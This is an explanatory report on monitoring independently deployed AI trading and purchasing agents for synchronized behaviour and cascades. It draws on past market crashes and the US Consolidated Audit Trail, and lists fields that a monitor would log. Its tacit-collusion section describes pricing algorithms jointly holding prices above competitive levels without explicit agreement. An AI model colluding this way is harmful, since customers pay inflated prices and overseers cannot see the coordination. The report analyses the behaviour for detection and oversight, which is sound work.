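# Detecting synchronized behavior among independently deployed AI agents before cascades occur

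## How separately owned agents come to act in unison

Firms now use software to buy supplies, set prices and trade securities, often with little human review of any single decision. Even when each firm runs its own software, the systems can act in unison. Suppose forty manufacturers each use 1,000 units a week of the same electronic component, and each has purchasing software with the same sensible instruction to keep enough stock to last through the supplier's delivery time. One morning a trade news service reports that a port closure has stretched delivery from eight weeks to twelve. Within a minute, all forty systems order four extra weeks' worth. The supplier, which normally gets orders for 40,000 units a week from these customers, receives orders for another 160,000. Nobody arranged this, and the systems exchanged no messages. A manager who looked at any one of the orders would probably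 approve it.

The purchasing systems in this example are agents, software systems that choose and carry out actions such as orders, bids or price changes with little human review. Many newer agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides such a trading agent into four parts, which take in market data and news, store past experience, make a decision and turn it into an order. But an agent doesn't need a language model, and a simple reordering rule can join a rush just as well. The deployer is the firm or person that runs an agent and is responsible for it. The model provider is the company that supplies the underlying AI model, and thousands of deployers who have never heard of each other can use the same provider.

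Synchronized behavior means that separate agents' actions coincide, for whatever reason, more often than they would if each agent decided independently. A cascade is a chain in which the effects of some agents' actions trigger further actions in the same direction. The forty orders are synchronized behavior but not yet a cascade, and whether they become one depends on what happens to the delivery time next.

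### Routes to unison

The simplest way for separately owned agents to act in unison is to react to the same signal. In April 2025 an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, swung from a loss of 4.7 percent to a gain of 3.4 percent, and trillions of dollars in market value appeared and then vanished. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, presents the episode as a case of trading models reacting together to one unverified input. People were also trading that day, and the study does not separate their orders from those placed by software. The episode is therefore good evidence that one false post can move a whole market, but weaker evidence of how much of the move came from software.

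Agents can also make similar decisions from different information because they run on the same model. Robinhood, a US brokerage, opened trading agents to its roughly 29 million customers in September 2026. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration that offered three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Robinhood is offering the cheapest model free until the end of the year and temporary free access to a few data providers, which steers customers towards the same model and data. Experiments are needed to show how similar the resulting trades are. Firms can also act alike without a common supplier. The AFM warns that high-frequency traders whose models optimize for the same short-lived patterns in orders and quotes can synchronize and reinforce one another.

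Automatic risk rules can also make agents act in unison, and they tend to act at the worst moment. A rule that sells a holding once it has lost 5 percent protects a single fund, but if fifty funds bought at about the same price and use the same rule, they will all send sell orders together. Something close to this happened recently among human-run hedge funds, many of which trade government bonds with borrowed money and follow similar strategies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that these funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields when they reduced their debt, though with little effect on other markets. Rules that limit orders rather than trigger sales can have a related effect. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body for wholesale markets, describes limits on price, order size and total position that are applied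 outside the AI before any order reaches the market. These keep a faulty model from building up a ruinous position, but if many firms reach their limits on the same afternoon, they all stop buying at once.

A shared signal, model or risk rule is a common cause that makes agents act alike without any influence between them. Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages, as when one agent's order changes a price or stock level that the others read. Agents are herding when they copy or rely on what others do, either directly or through prices.

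*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a herding loop in electricity trading. A mildly favorable forecast about renewable power pushes a sentiment score over the threshold that several trading bots use, so the bots buy and the price rises slightly. Other agents and some people follow a momentum strategy (buy what is rising), so they buy too. Trade publications then write about the rising price, which raises the sentiment score again and starts another round. The researchers constructed this scenario from known capabilities of trading software and do not claim to have observed the whole loop. It is most useful for showing that, from outside, bots responding to a common cause look the same as the buyers who herd after them.

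The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, seems to divide the problem similarly. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), in November the committee looked at agents that respond to similar information and at agents that interact across institutions.

### Tacit collusion is a separate problem

Rival sellers' pricing agents may also move together because it is profitable. In tacit collusion, rivals sustain high prices or another joint advantage without an explicit agreement. In the process Darius and colleagues describe, one firm's algorithm tries a slightly higher price. A competitor's algorithm detects the change and raises its own price, since it can keep its market share and earn more on each sale. When the first algorithm detects that the increase held, it keeps the higher price or raises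 it further, all without any communication between the two firms' managers.

Collusion differs from the component rush in who gains. The forty manufacturers all end up worse off if they bid against each other for scarce parts, and any of them would gladly have ordered on a different day. Colluding sellers all profit at their customers' expense for as long as the arrangement lasts. A detector built for one can easily miss the other, because a rush appears as a burst of orders in one direction, while collusion may appear as a price that stays above the competitive level for months with no burst.

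Herding and collusion can overlap. A single vendor's pricing software can serve as a hub that gives competing firms the same recommendations, as alleged in the US case over RealPage's rent-setting software. The firms' behavior then has a common cause and also benefits them jointly. Darius and colleagues also suggest that sellers' algorithms could collude by using a price rise caused by herding to push prices up further.

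### When unison becomes a cascade

Forty simultaneous orders do no harm if the supplier has 160,000 spare units in its warehouse. They may even help if the port really is closed, because the supplier learns of the extra demand at once and can book air freight or add a shift sooner than if the orders had arrived over a month. A fast common reaction to true news likewise brings a share price to its proper level sooner. If the news about the port is false, the firms are left with inventory they did not need, but there is no further damage as long as nothing reacts to the orders themselves.

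Now suppose the warehouse is empty and the factory makes 80,000 units a week, half for the forty firms and half for other customers. The extra 160,000 units take two weeks to produce, so the supplier's quoted delivery time rises from twelve weeks to fourteen. Every agent reads the new quote and, following its instruction, orders two more weeks' worth. Together these orders come to 80,000 units, which adds another week of production and raises the quote to fifteen. The next rounds add half a week, then a quarter, and so on until delivery time settles at sixteen weeks. The original four-week delay has doubled to eight.

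If the forty firms had been the factory's only customers, and it had a matching capacity of 40,000 units a week, the first round would have added four weeks to the delivery time. Each later round would have added another four weeks until somebody overrode the agents or cancelled orders.

The feedback gain determines which of the two outcomes occurs. In a market for shares or power, the gain is the fraction of a price move that returns as a further move because agents react to it. In the example, delivery time takes the place of price. The total disturbance equals the first disturbance divided by one minus the gain. A gain of 0.5 doubles the original shock, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 by ten. At 1, a runaway begins. Because the total rises so steeply as the gain approaches 1, a market can absorb several shocks without much trouble and then, after a small increase in the number of agents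 following the same rule, overreact badly to the next one.

The gain can also change within a market. It falls when some participants trade against the trend, like the contrarian agents in Darius and colleagues' scenario, which sell into a bubble and buy in a crash. It rises when those participants withdraw, because each order then moves the price further. This can happen within minutes, as it did in the US Flash Crash of 2010.

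### Why checking each agent alone is not enough

In the example, the gain is one half because the forty firms buy half of the factory's output. That fraction does not appear in any agent's code or any firm's records. An auditor who tested the agents one at a time would find that each had ordered what its instruction required, and would pass all forty both before and after the delivery time doubled.

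Testing against past data misses the same problem. Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues survey, 80 tested a system that issues trading decisions, by backtest, simulation, benchmark or live trading. A backtest replays old prices, which do not change in response to the agent's orders or to those of ten thousand copies of it. An agent can therefore do very well in a backtest and still belong to a population with a gain close to 1.

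The AFM reaches the same conclusion for capital markets, arguing that even when every firm follows sound practice, the models can amplify one another and produce outcomes "that no single participant can foresee or control". Checking each firm separately could make things worse if it leads them all to adopt the same approved rule. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, therefore asks whether the system can observe and contain the resulting behavior, as well as whether firms can use models well.

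### How far such agents are in use

Agents are common in trading if any automated system counts as one. According to the FMSB, many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Systems that plan and trade on their own are much rarer. In February 2026 the FMSB found AI mostly inside modules of larger systems under human supervision, such as a volume forecast that feeds a conventional order-splitting program. To its knowledge, generative AI was not trading directly, and it described autonomous dealing between AI systems as "not yet a reality". In April the AFM judged that fully autonomous trading by agents was not widespread. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source is the FMSB review, so the two are not independent evidence, and the review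 rests on discussions with the industry body's own members.

The newest figures come from retail trading, where adoption has been faster. Roberts reports that by late September 2026, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents through an earlier tool meant for technical users, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. That is about 200 per account per day, which suggests that the count includes more than completed trades. The sums are still small. According to the transcript of Robinhood's third-quarter earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), customers held over $250 million in these accounts by then, less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. Other brokerages and crypto firms, including eToro and Coinbase, also let customers connect their own agents.

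*Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* (Banking Exchange) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which a larger share, 52 percent of finance firms, already use agentic AI. That figure covers any kind of use, so it doesn't show how many firms let an agent trade. Official concern has grown. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

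The evidence is patchier for pricing and purchasing. Darius and colleagues cite reports that RealPage captured up to 80 percent of the market in certain segments, which would make shared pricing software the norm there. Software that only recommends rents is not quite an agent, but it comes close if landlords accept its recommendations without much thought. Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with people still completing the purchase, while technology and payment firms worked to automate that last step. She was describing shopping and payments, and did not say how many factories let software reorder parts unattended.

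### What a monitor has to do

To detect synchronized buying by the forty purchasing agents before their second round of orders, a monitor would first have to record each order's exact time, deployer, agent and model, because no manufacturer sees the other thirty-nine's orders. It would then have to measure whether the orders coincide more than independent decisions would. The next step is to explain the coincidence. If the shortage report alone caused it, the rush may be over within a minute, but if the agents are responding to delivery times that their own orders have lengthened, more orders will follow. An alarm must come early enough for somebody to act on it, and rarely enough that people still pay attention to it. Somebody must also have the means and authority to stop or slow the agents, preferably without cutting off the one manufacturer that really is about to run out of parts.

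## What the records of past market cascades showed

Investigators have done much of this detection work for three market disruptions, but only after they happened. In each one, automated traders or funds guided by computer models moved together with no sign that they had agreed to do so. What investigators could learn depended on their data. For the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, they had records of every trade in the market where the fall began, including the buyer's and seller's account numbers. For the losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007, outside researchers had only public prices and volumes. For the swing in US government bonds on 15 October 2014, officials had detailed records from the main electronic venues but not from the whole market.

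### 6 May 2010, account by account

The Flash Crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Funds that own shares can sell these contracts to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in a joint report. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

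At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds or less, bought some of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought some while selling the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

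Shortly before 2:45 the fast traders began selling the roughly 2,000 contracts they had bought, and prices fell faster. They then mostly traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. A second later, buy orders in the whole E-mini market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the morning's level. The large seller had averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute, so it alone could have filled these orders in less than half a minute. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

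Individual shares kept falling longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

The selling rule was dangerous because it used trading volume to gauge whether buyers were available. If ordinary buyers and sellers trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass 20,000 contracts among themselves in that first minute, the algorithm sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared.

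#### How the accounts were sorted

The E-mini had no officially designated market makers, so no register listed the role each account played. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues inferred those roles from the trades. Their data came from an audit trail, a time-stamped record that links each action to the party behind it. For every trade from 3 to 6 May, they had the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second. A sequence number showed the order of trades within the same second, and a flag marked which side had traded against an order already waiting.

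More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days. The researchers first looked for intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account had to pass three tests on the days before the crash:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of its daily volume.
- Its position from minute to minute typically strayed from that closing position by no more than 0.5 percent of its daily volume. (The exact measure is the square root of the mean squared deviation, averaged over three days.)

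An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore finish about 500 contracts long or short, and its position during the day could typically differ from that level by about 50 contracts. The researchers then divided the market as follows.

| Type of trader | Rule |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades on 3–5 May |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries, about 190 active on an average day |
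| Small Traders | Fewer than 10 contracts that day |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | At least 10 contracts, and a closing position of at least 15 percent of the day's volume, long or short |
| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, including arbitrageurs |

The first two labels rest on 3–5 May alone, so an intermediary that abandoned its usual habits in the crash keeps its label, and the researchers can detect the change. An exchange could have drawn up the same list on the evening of 5 May. The "fundamental" labels depend on a trader's position at the close of the day of the crash, so nobody could have applied them at 2:40 that afternoon. The researchers also warn that their cutoffs suit this sample and may need changing for other markets, although a separate machine-learning method without preset cutoffs produced similar results.

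#### What the sorting revealed

While prices fell, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts on that day or the three days before it, so they could not have absorbed the difference even if they had all stayed in the market. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess contracts, probably while selling shares to offset them.

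The researchers next tested whether the intermediaries had changed their behavior. For each second, they related the change in a group's holdings to its existing holdings and to price changes over that second and the previous twenty. They then checked whether this relationship was different during the fall, from 2:32 until the pause. It was different for Market Makers, but for High Frequency Traders only one of the price coefficients differed significantly. The period lasts less than fourteen minutes, so the test could have missed a modest change. Still, a monitor that looked for fast traders departing from their normal pattern would probably have detected little during the collapse.

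These traders also acted alike on quiet days. From 3 to 5 May they accounted for 34 percent of the buying that took up waiting sell orders. Their share was 58 percent in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked up and 15 percent in the first 100 afterwards. They were evidently reacting to similar signals at the same time and buying just ahead of slower traders. Synchronized behavior was normal in this market, so an alarm triggered by it alone would have sounded on quiet days too.

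Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in the December 2010 draft of *The Flash Crash* that fast traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. The version accepted by a journal in 2016 instead emphasizes that these traders did not change their pattern of trading during the crash. Both can be true, because selling 2,000 contracts is routine in a deep market but harmful when there are almost no buyers.

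#### Who was to blame

The day after the regulators' final report, CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the attention given to the mutual fund company. It said the company's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's 5.7 million, and less than 9 percent of volume while the order was running. It also called the trades genuine hedging and said its own safeguards had worked as designed. The percentages are a weak defense because volume included the contracts that fast traders were passing around, and the order was about 12 times the roughly 6,000 contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold.

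The timing of the sales is a better argument in the seller's favor. By 2:45 its algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts. After the pause, it sold most of the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The order can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself, so the state of the rest of the market must have mattered a great deal. Chilton (2010) took much the same view in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, finding "no one culprit".

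Even basic facts about the order were in dispute. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who examined the seller's trades and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best price available.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The authorities alleged that his large sell orders had added to the imbalance in the E-mini on 6 May, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. By their account, he had turned his program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, so he was at most one contributor.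 Kirilenko and colleagues could not have spotted him because their data left out orders that never executed, including the deceptive orders a spoofer places and cancels.

### August 2007, from public prices alone

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds reported the worst losses in their history. These funds used models to pick hundreds of shares to own and hundreds to sell short (a bet that the price will fall). The two sides balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market was not supposed to hurt them. On 7 and 8 August they lost heavily, although share and bond markets barely moved. By the following week, press reports put the month's losses at 5 to 30 percent for some of the best-known funds.

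Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' positions, which funds, brokers and lenders keep secret. Instead, they calculated what a simple strategy of the same general kind as the funds' would have earned each day. The strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells those that did better. If a share returned R yesterday and the average return of N shares was M, its weight in the portfolio is −(R − M)/N, so a share that lagged the average by 2 percent gets twice the weight of one that lagged by 1 percent.

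This strategy normally earns a little each day because part of yesterday's move tends to reverse. It loses money if somebody sells off a large portfolio over several days, because yesterday's losers keep falling and yesterday's winners keep rising as the seller buys them back to close its short positions. The strategy's losses can therefore serve as a rough detector of forced selling by parties nobody can see.

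The simulated strategy lost 1.16 percent on 7 August, 2.83 percent on the 8th and 2.86 percent on the 9th. In 2006 its returns had typically varied by about half a percent a day. On the 10th it gained 5.92 percent, which left it down 0.43 percent for the week. The quick rebound suggests that selling pressure had moved prices, rather than news about the companies. Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had sold off its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments, and that this pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings. As those funds cut positions to limit their losses, they pushed prices further. The funds that cut back missed part of the rebound.

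Khandani and Lo's account fits the general definition of a cascade, but it is an inference that no fund confirmed. They called their hypotheses tentative and asked readers to be skeptical. A comparison with August 1998, when Russia's default set off forced selling by bond funds, supports their account a little. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress that month, so it doesn't lose money in every financial crisis.

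In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used finer data and found earlier traces. They ranked the shares in the S&P 1500 by five well-known measures. Three are value measures, which compare a company's price with its book value, earnings or cash flow, and two track momentum in its price or earnings. For each measure, they simulated a portfolio that owned the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short. The three value portfolios began to drift downward at the start of July.

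Khandani and Lo also looked at trading volume, because a drift like that could mean only that investors had changed their minds about cheap shares. When funds that rely on these rankings close their positions, they must sell the shares they own and buy back those they have sold short, so trading should be unusually heavy at both extremes. For each day, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in turnover (the fraction of a company's shares that changed hands) could be explained by a share's distance from the middle of the five rankings. The figure had never passed 5 percent before July, but it climbed late that month and exceeded 10 percent in early August.

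Trade-by-trade prices suggest a more exact sequence. A burst of selling ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August. A longer one ran from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August, a day before the heavy losses that stood out in the daily data. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also seem to have pulled back, so each remaining order moved prices further.

In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some industry professionals already knew what had happened. A year later they withdrew this claim and suggested that even those directly involved may not have understood what was happening around them. Each fund could see its own losses and sales, but none could see how its holdings overlapped with those of other funds.

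### 15 October 2014, a swing without a crash

In 2014, US Treasury prices moved sharply in the other direction, upward. Five US authorities, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two regulators that had studied the Flash Crash, examined the episode in a joint staff report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the 10-year bond, which falls when the price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then came back. Over the full day the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. The daily range had been larger only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement. The only obvious news on October 15 was a weak retail sales report about an hour before the surge.

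The staff had records of trades in Treasury futures and on the main electronic platforms where dealers and trading firms trade the bonds themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the staff sorted traders by organizational structure, a simpler method that separated bank dealers from firms that trade only with their own money, and both from hedge funds and asset managers. These labels are available in advance, even at 9:33 in the morning. But they describe only the type of firm, and two desks at similar firms may follow opposite strategies.

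Firms trading their own money, mostly at high speed, accounted for more than half of the volume, and their share grew during the twelve minutes. Their aggressive buying made up much of the imbalance as prices climbed. They also kept posting orders for others to trade against, though in smaller sizes, while bank dealers quoted much wider gaps between their buying and selling prices. Some of the volume came from separate programs at the same firm trading with each other. The staff found no single cause and no equivalent of the 75,000-contract order. This makes the episode the best evidence of the three that prices can move sharply and reverse without one large buyer or seller starting the move.

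### Which signs came first

In both 2010 and 2014, the number of orders waiting to trade fell well before prices moved sharply. Anyone could have seen this, since CME publishes the orders at the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini in real time. On 6 May 2010, the number had already fallen before the large sale started. But order books also thin out on many days when traders are nervous and no cascade follows, and neither investigation established how often. VPIN, a more elaborate indicator that estimates how one-sided trading has become, reached abnormal levels hours before the Flash Crash, according to its inventors, though other researchers dispute its value as a warning.

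The 2007 signs gave more time, perhaps two weeks between the jump in turnover and the worst losses. In a study at the time, Goldman Sachs Asset Management, which ran one of the stricken funds, doubted that there had been "any obvious early warning signs". The July pattern counts against this, but Khandani and Lo found it only in hindsight, when they knew which five rankings to use. They also tested it on less than a year of data, which included only one crisis. Their turnover measure stayed above 5 percent for the last three months of the sample, through November, which they take to mean that funds were still closing positions. An alarm set at 5 percent would therefore have stayed on for those three months, although no second crash occurred.

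| | August 2007 | May 2010 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public prices and volumes | Every E-mini trade, by account | Futures and electronic bond trades, by type of firm |
| What moved together | Portfolios built on similar rankings | Fast traders, second by second | Fast traders' buying, and cuts in the size of their quotes |
| Public signs beforehand | Losses on value shares, then unusual turnover | Shrinking order book | Shrinking order book |
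| Needed private records | Who sold first (still unknown) | The selling rule, and how little fast traders would hold | Which types of firm bought, and which trades were with themselves |
| Official or first academic account | Within months | Under five months | Nine months |

Account-level data were most useful for distinguishing trading volume from traders' willingness to hold contracts. In public data, the market looked very active in the last seconds before the 2010 pause. Only the account-level data showed that traders were passing the same contracts back and forth.

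How long it took to explain a cascade depended on the question. On 9 August 2007, while losses were still mounting, an analyst named Rothman released a note that blamed funds selling off similar positions. He needed only the public performance of the standard rankings. In 2010, officials published a preliminary report within twelve days of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that investigators had by then counted about 250 firms active in the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., and had identified one that only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. Finding the biggest seller therefore took days, but the final report, which explained how everyone else had reacted, did not come out until 30 September.

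Academic review took even longer. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), the journal version of their second paper, appeared three and a half years after August 2007, and Kirilenko and colleagues needed more than six years to publish their study. None of the investigators produced a full account in time to help anyone trading that day.

### What carries over to agents built on language models

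The programs involved in past market cascades were mostly rule-based. The 2010 selling algorithm's rule can be stated in one sentence, and an investigator who has it and the volume figures can work out almost exactly what the algorithm would do next. People were also more involved than the word "automated" suggests. In 2007, funds used models to choose shares, but the decision to cut positions probably often came from a risk manager or a lender asking for more collateral.

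The feedback between orders and prices carries over to AI agents, because a sell order lowers the price by the same amount whether a fixed rule or a language model sent it. The limit on how much intermediaries will hold carries over too. Sorting accounts by behavior should also still work, at least as a start, because it requires no knowledge of the software behind an account. It might even identify a group of agents that run on the same undisclosed model, if they trade alike.

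The assumption that behavior stays stable is harder to apply to language-model agents. Kirilenko and colleagues could label an account on 5 May and rely on that label on 6 May. A language-model agent may act as an intermediary all week, then start selling persistently after reading one headline or because its provider updated the model overnight. Such agents would need to be relabeled often, and changes of type might also be worth recording.

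Khandani and Lo could also easily guess which rankings the funds had in common, because researchers had written about cheap shares and momentum for decades. There is no comparable list of the tendencies that language models share. If thousands of agents pick the same companies because of something in their training data, their picks may match none of the standard rankings, in which case a test built on those rankings would miss the pattern.

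Monitors may have more time when agents consult a language model before every order. The model usually takes seconds or longer to reach a decision, so such agents are unlikely to trade 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds. However, agents can also hand orders to conventional execution software. A slow judgment shared by many agents then sets off many fast programs at once, some of which may follow rules as simple as trading 9 percent of the last minute's volume.

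## Recording which agent did what, and when

The account records behind the Flash Crash study did not show which accounts ran the same software. Anyone who monitors AI agents also needs to know which of them run the same software.

### What to record

A monitor would ideally record eight facts about every action, whether the action is an order for shares, a price change or a purchase of parts.

| Field | What it makes detectable | What is lost without it |
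|---|---|---|
| Action, including changes and cancellations | Rushes in one direction, and buyers withdrawing | Warning signs that appear before any trade takes place |
| Size | Whether the combined orders exceed what the market can absorb | The difference between forty trivial orders and forty huge ones |
| Time | How tightly actions bunch together, and who moved first | The difference between a one-minute rush and an ordinary busy day |
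| Deployer | Separate firms acting alike | One firm's forty programs may pass for forty firms |
| Agent | Which of a firm's systems acted, and whether its habits have changed | The means to stop one agent without stopping the whole firm |
| Model and version | A shared model behind unrelated firms | A common cause may pass for copying or coincidence |
| Data feeds read, and when | A shared signal, such as one false headline | What each agent could have known when it acted |
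| Automatic rule that fired | Stop-losses or position limits triggering together | A mechanical sale may pass for a judgment about the news |

The time at which an agent last read its data before acting is easy to overlook. Suppose one agent sells at 10:00:05 and another sells at 10:00:08. If the second agent last read market prices at 10:00:04 and spent four seconds deciding, it can't have been reacting to the first sale. To someone who had only the order times, the second agent would seem to have copied the first.

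The model field needs a version because a provider can update a model overnight for thousands of deployers. Ideally, the record would also identify the agent's standing instructions, or prompt. A firm could do this without disclosing the text by recording a hash, a short code computed from the text. Identical prompts produce identical hashes, but changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so a monitor would miss that two firms had each adapted the same vendor's template.

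### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

For decades, US regulators found out who had traded shares by sending brokers questionnaires called blue sheets. They later added separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). On 26 May 2010, twenty days after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a single record of orders across the whole stock market, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It gave a broader reason than the crash, saying that trading had become fast, electronic and scattered over many venues. One aim, which the SEC restated in March 2026, was to help regulators reconstruct market events. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report the system fully in place until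 July 2024.

The CAT's main achievement is linking different firms' records of the same order. Suppose a fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares, and the broker sends 6,000 to one exchange and 4,000 to another, then cancels part of the second order. Each firm reports its own step under its own order number. The CAT's operator joins these numbers into a chain with one identifier, so a regulator can follow the order from the first instruction to the last trade or cancellation. A separate customer code lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers. The electronic blue sheets, which regulators still use, contain only completed trades, so they don't show a spoofer's canceled orders.

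The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, which is a serious gap for studying cascades. The 2010 fall began in a futures contract, so an investigator who repeated that work today would still have to match the CAT against the futures exchange's own records. The 2012 rule also gives firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, so regulators can use the CAT to explain a cascade afterward but not to detect one in progress.

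#### Cost and privacy fights

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and their budget for 2026 is about $156 million. Volume explains part of the overrun. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. In March 2026 the SEC approved further savings. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reported that the SEC shortened how long the system must keep data and dropped functions that regulators seldom used. The SEC also removed the numbers that identify large traders, those who trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day.

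The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail required names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers for individual investors. Critics argued that collecting this data violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and would attract hackers. The head of the American Securities Association, which led the opposition, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC scaled back the requirement in steps between 2020 and January 2026, when it ended the collection of personal details and let the exchanges delete what they already held. The customer codes remain, but a regulator who wants the name behind one must ask the broker.

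Opponents also filed a class action in Texas challenging the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all, and in February 2026 the judge extended a pause in that case until July. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the CAT's funding plan. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026, in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), and opponents challenged it eight days later.

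On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and fund it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now, directly to the SEC or an operator it chooses. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Much of the industry had asked for something similar. SIFMA, the main trade group for US securities firms, argued in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the existing arrangement had led to insular decisions and large overruns. FINRA (2026), the industry body that oversees brokers, defended the CAT as essential to market oversight. FINRA has an interest here because its subsidiary operates the system, but combining the older records was slow and error-prone, which supports its point.

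### When a clock error reverses the order of events

Joining records from different firms shows who acted first only if the firms' clocks agree. The CAT NMS Plan requires exchanges to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of official US time, according to its *Clock Synchronization Assessment* (2017). Brokers have had a much looser limit of 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), which the new proposal would keep for most clocks. Clocks used only for orders handled by hand may be off by up to a second.

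Suppose Firm A sells shares at exactly 10:00:00, and Firm B's program reacts by selling 30 milliseconds later. A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast and B's is 20 milliseconds slow, both within the brokers' limit.

| | True time | Clock error | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A sells | 10:00:00.000 | +0.040 s | 10:00:00.040 |
| Firm B sells | 10:00:00.030 | −0.020 s | 10:00:00.010 |

In the combined record, B sells 30 milliseconds before A. A monitor looking for the agent that started the selling would pick the wrong firm and might stop the wrong agent.

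If every clock is within *e* of the true time, the recorded sequence of two events can be wrong when they happen less than 2*e* apart. That window is 100 milliseconds for two brokers and 0.2 milliseconds for two exchanges. When two orders reach the same exchange, a single clock timestamps both, so the record shows which arrived first. But the firms may have made their decisions in a different sequence, which only their own clocks can show.

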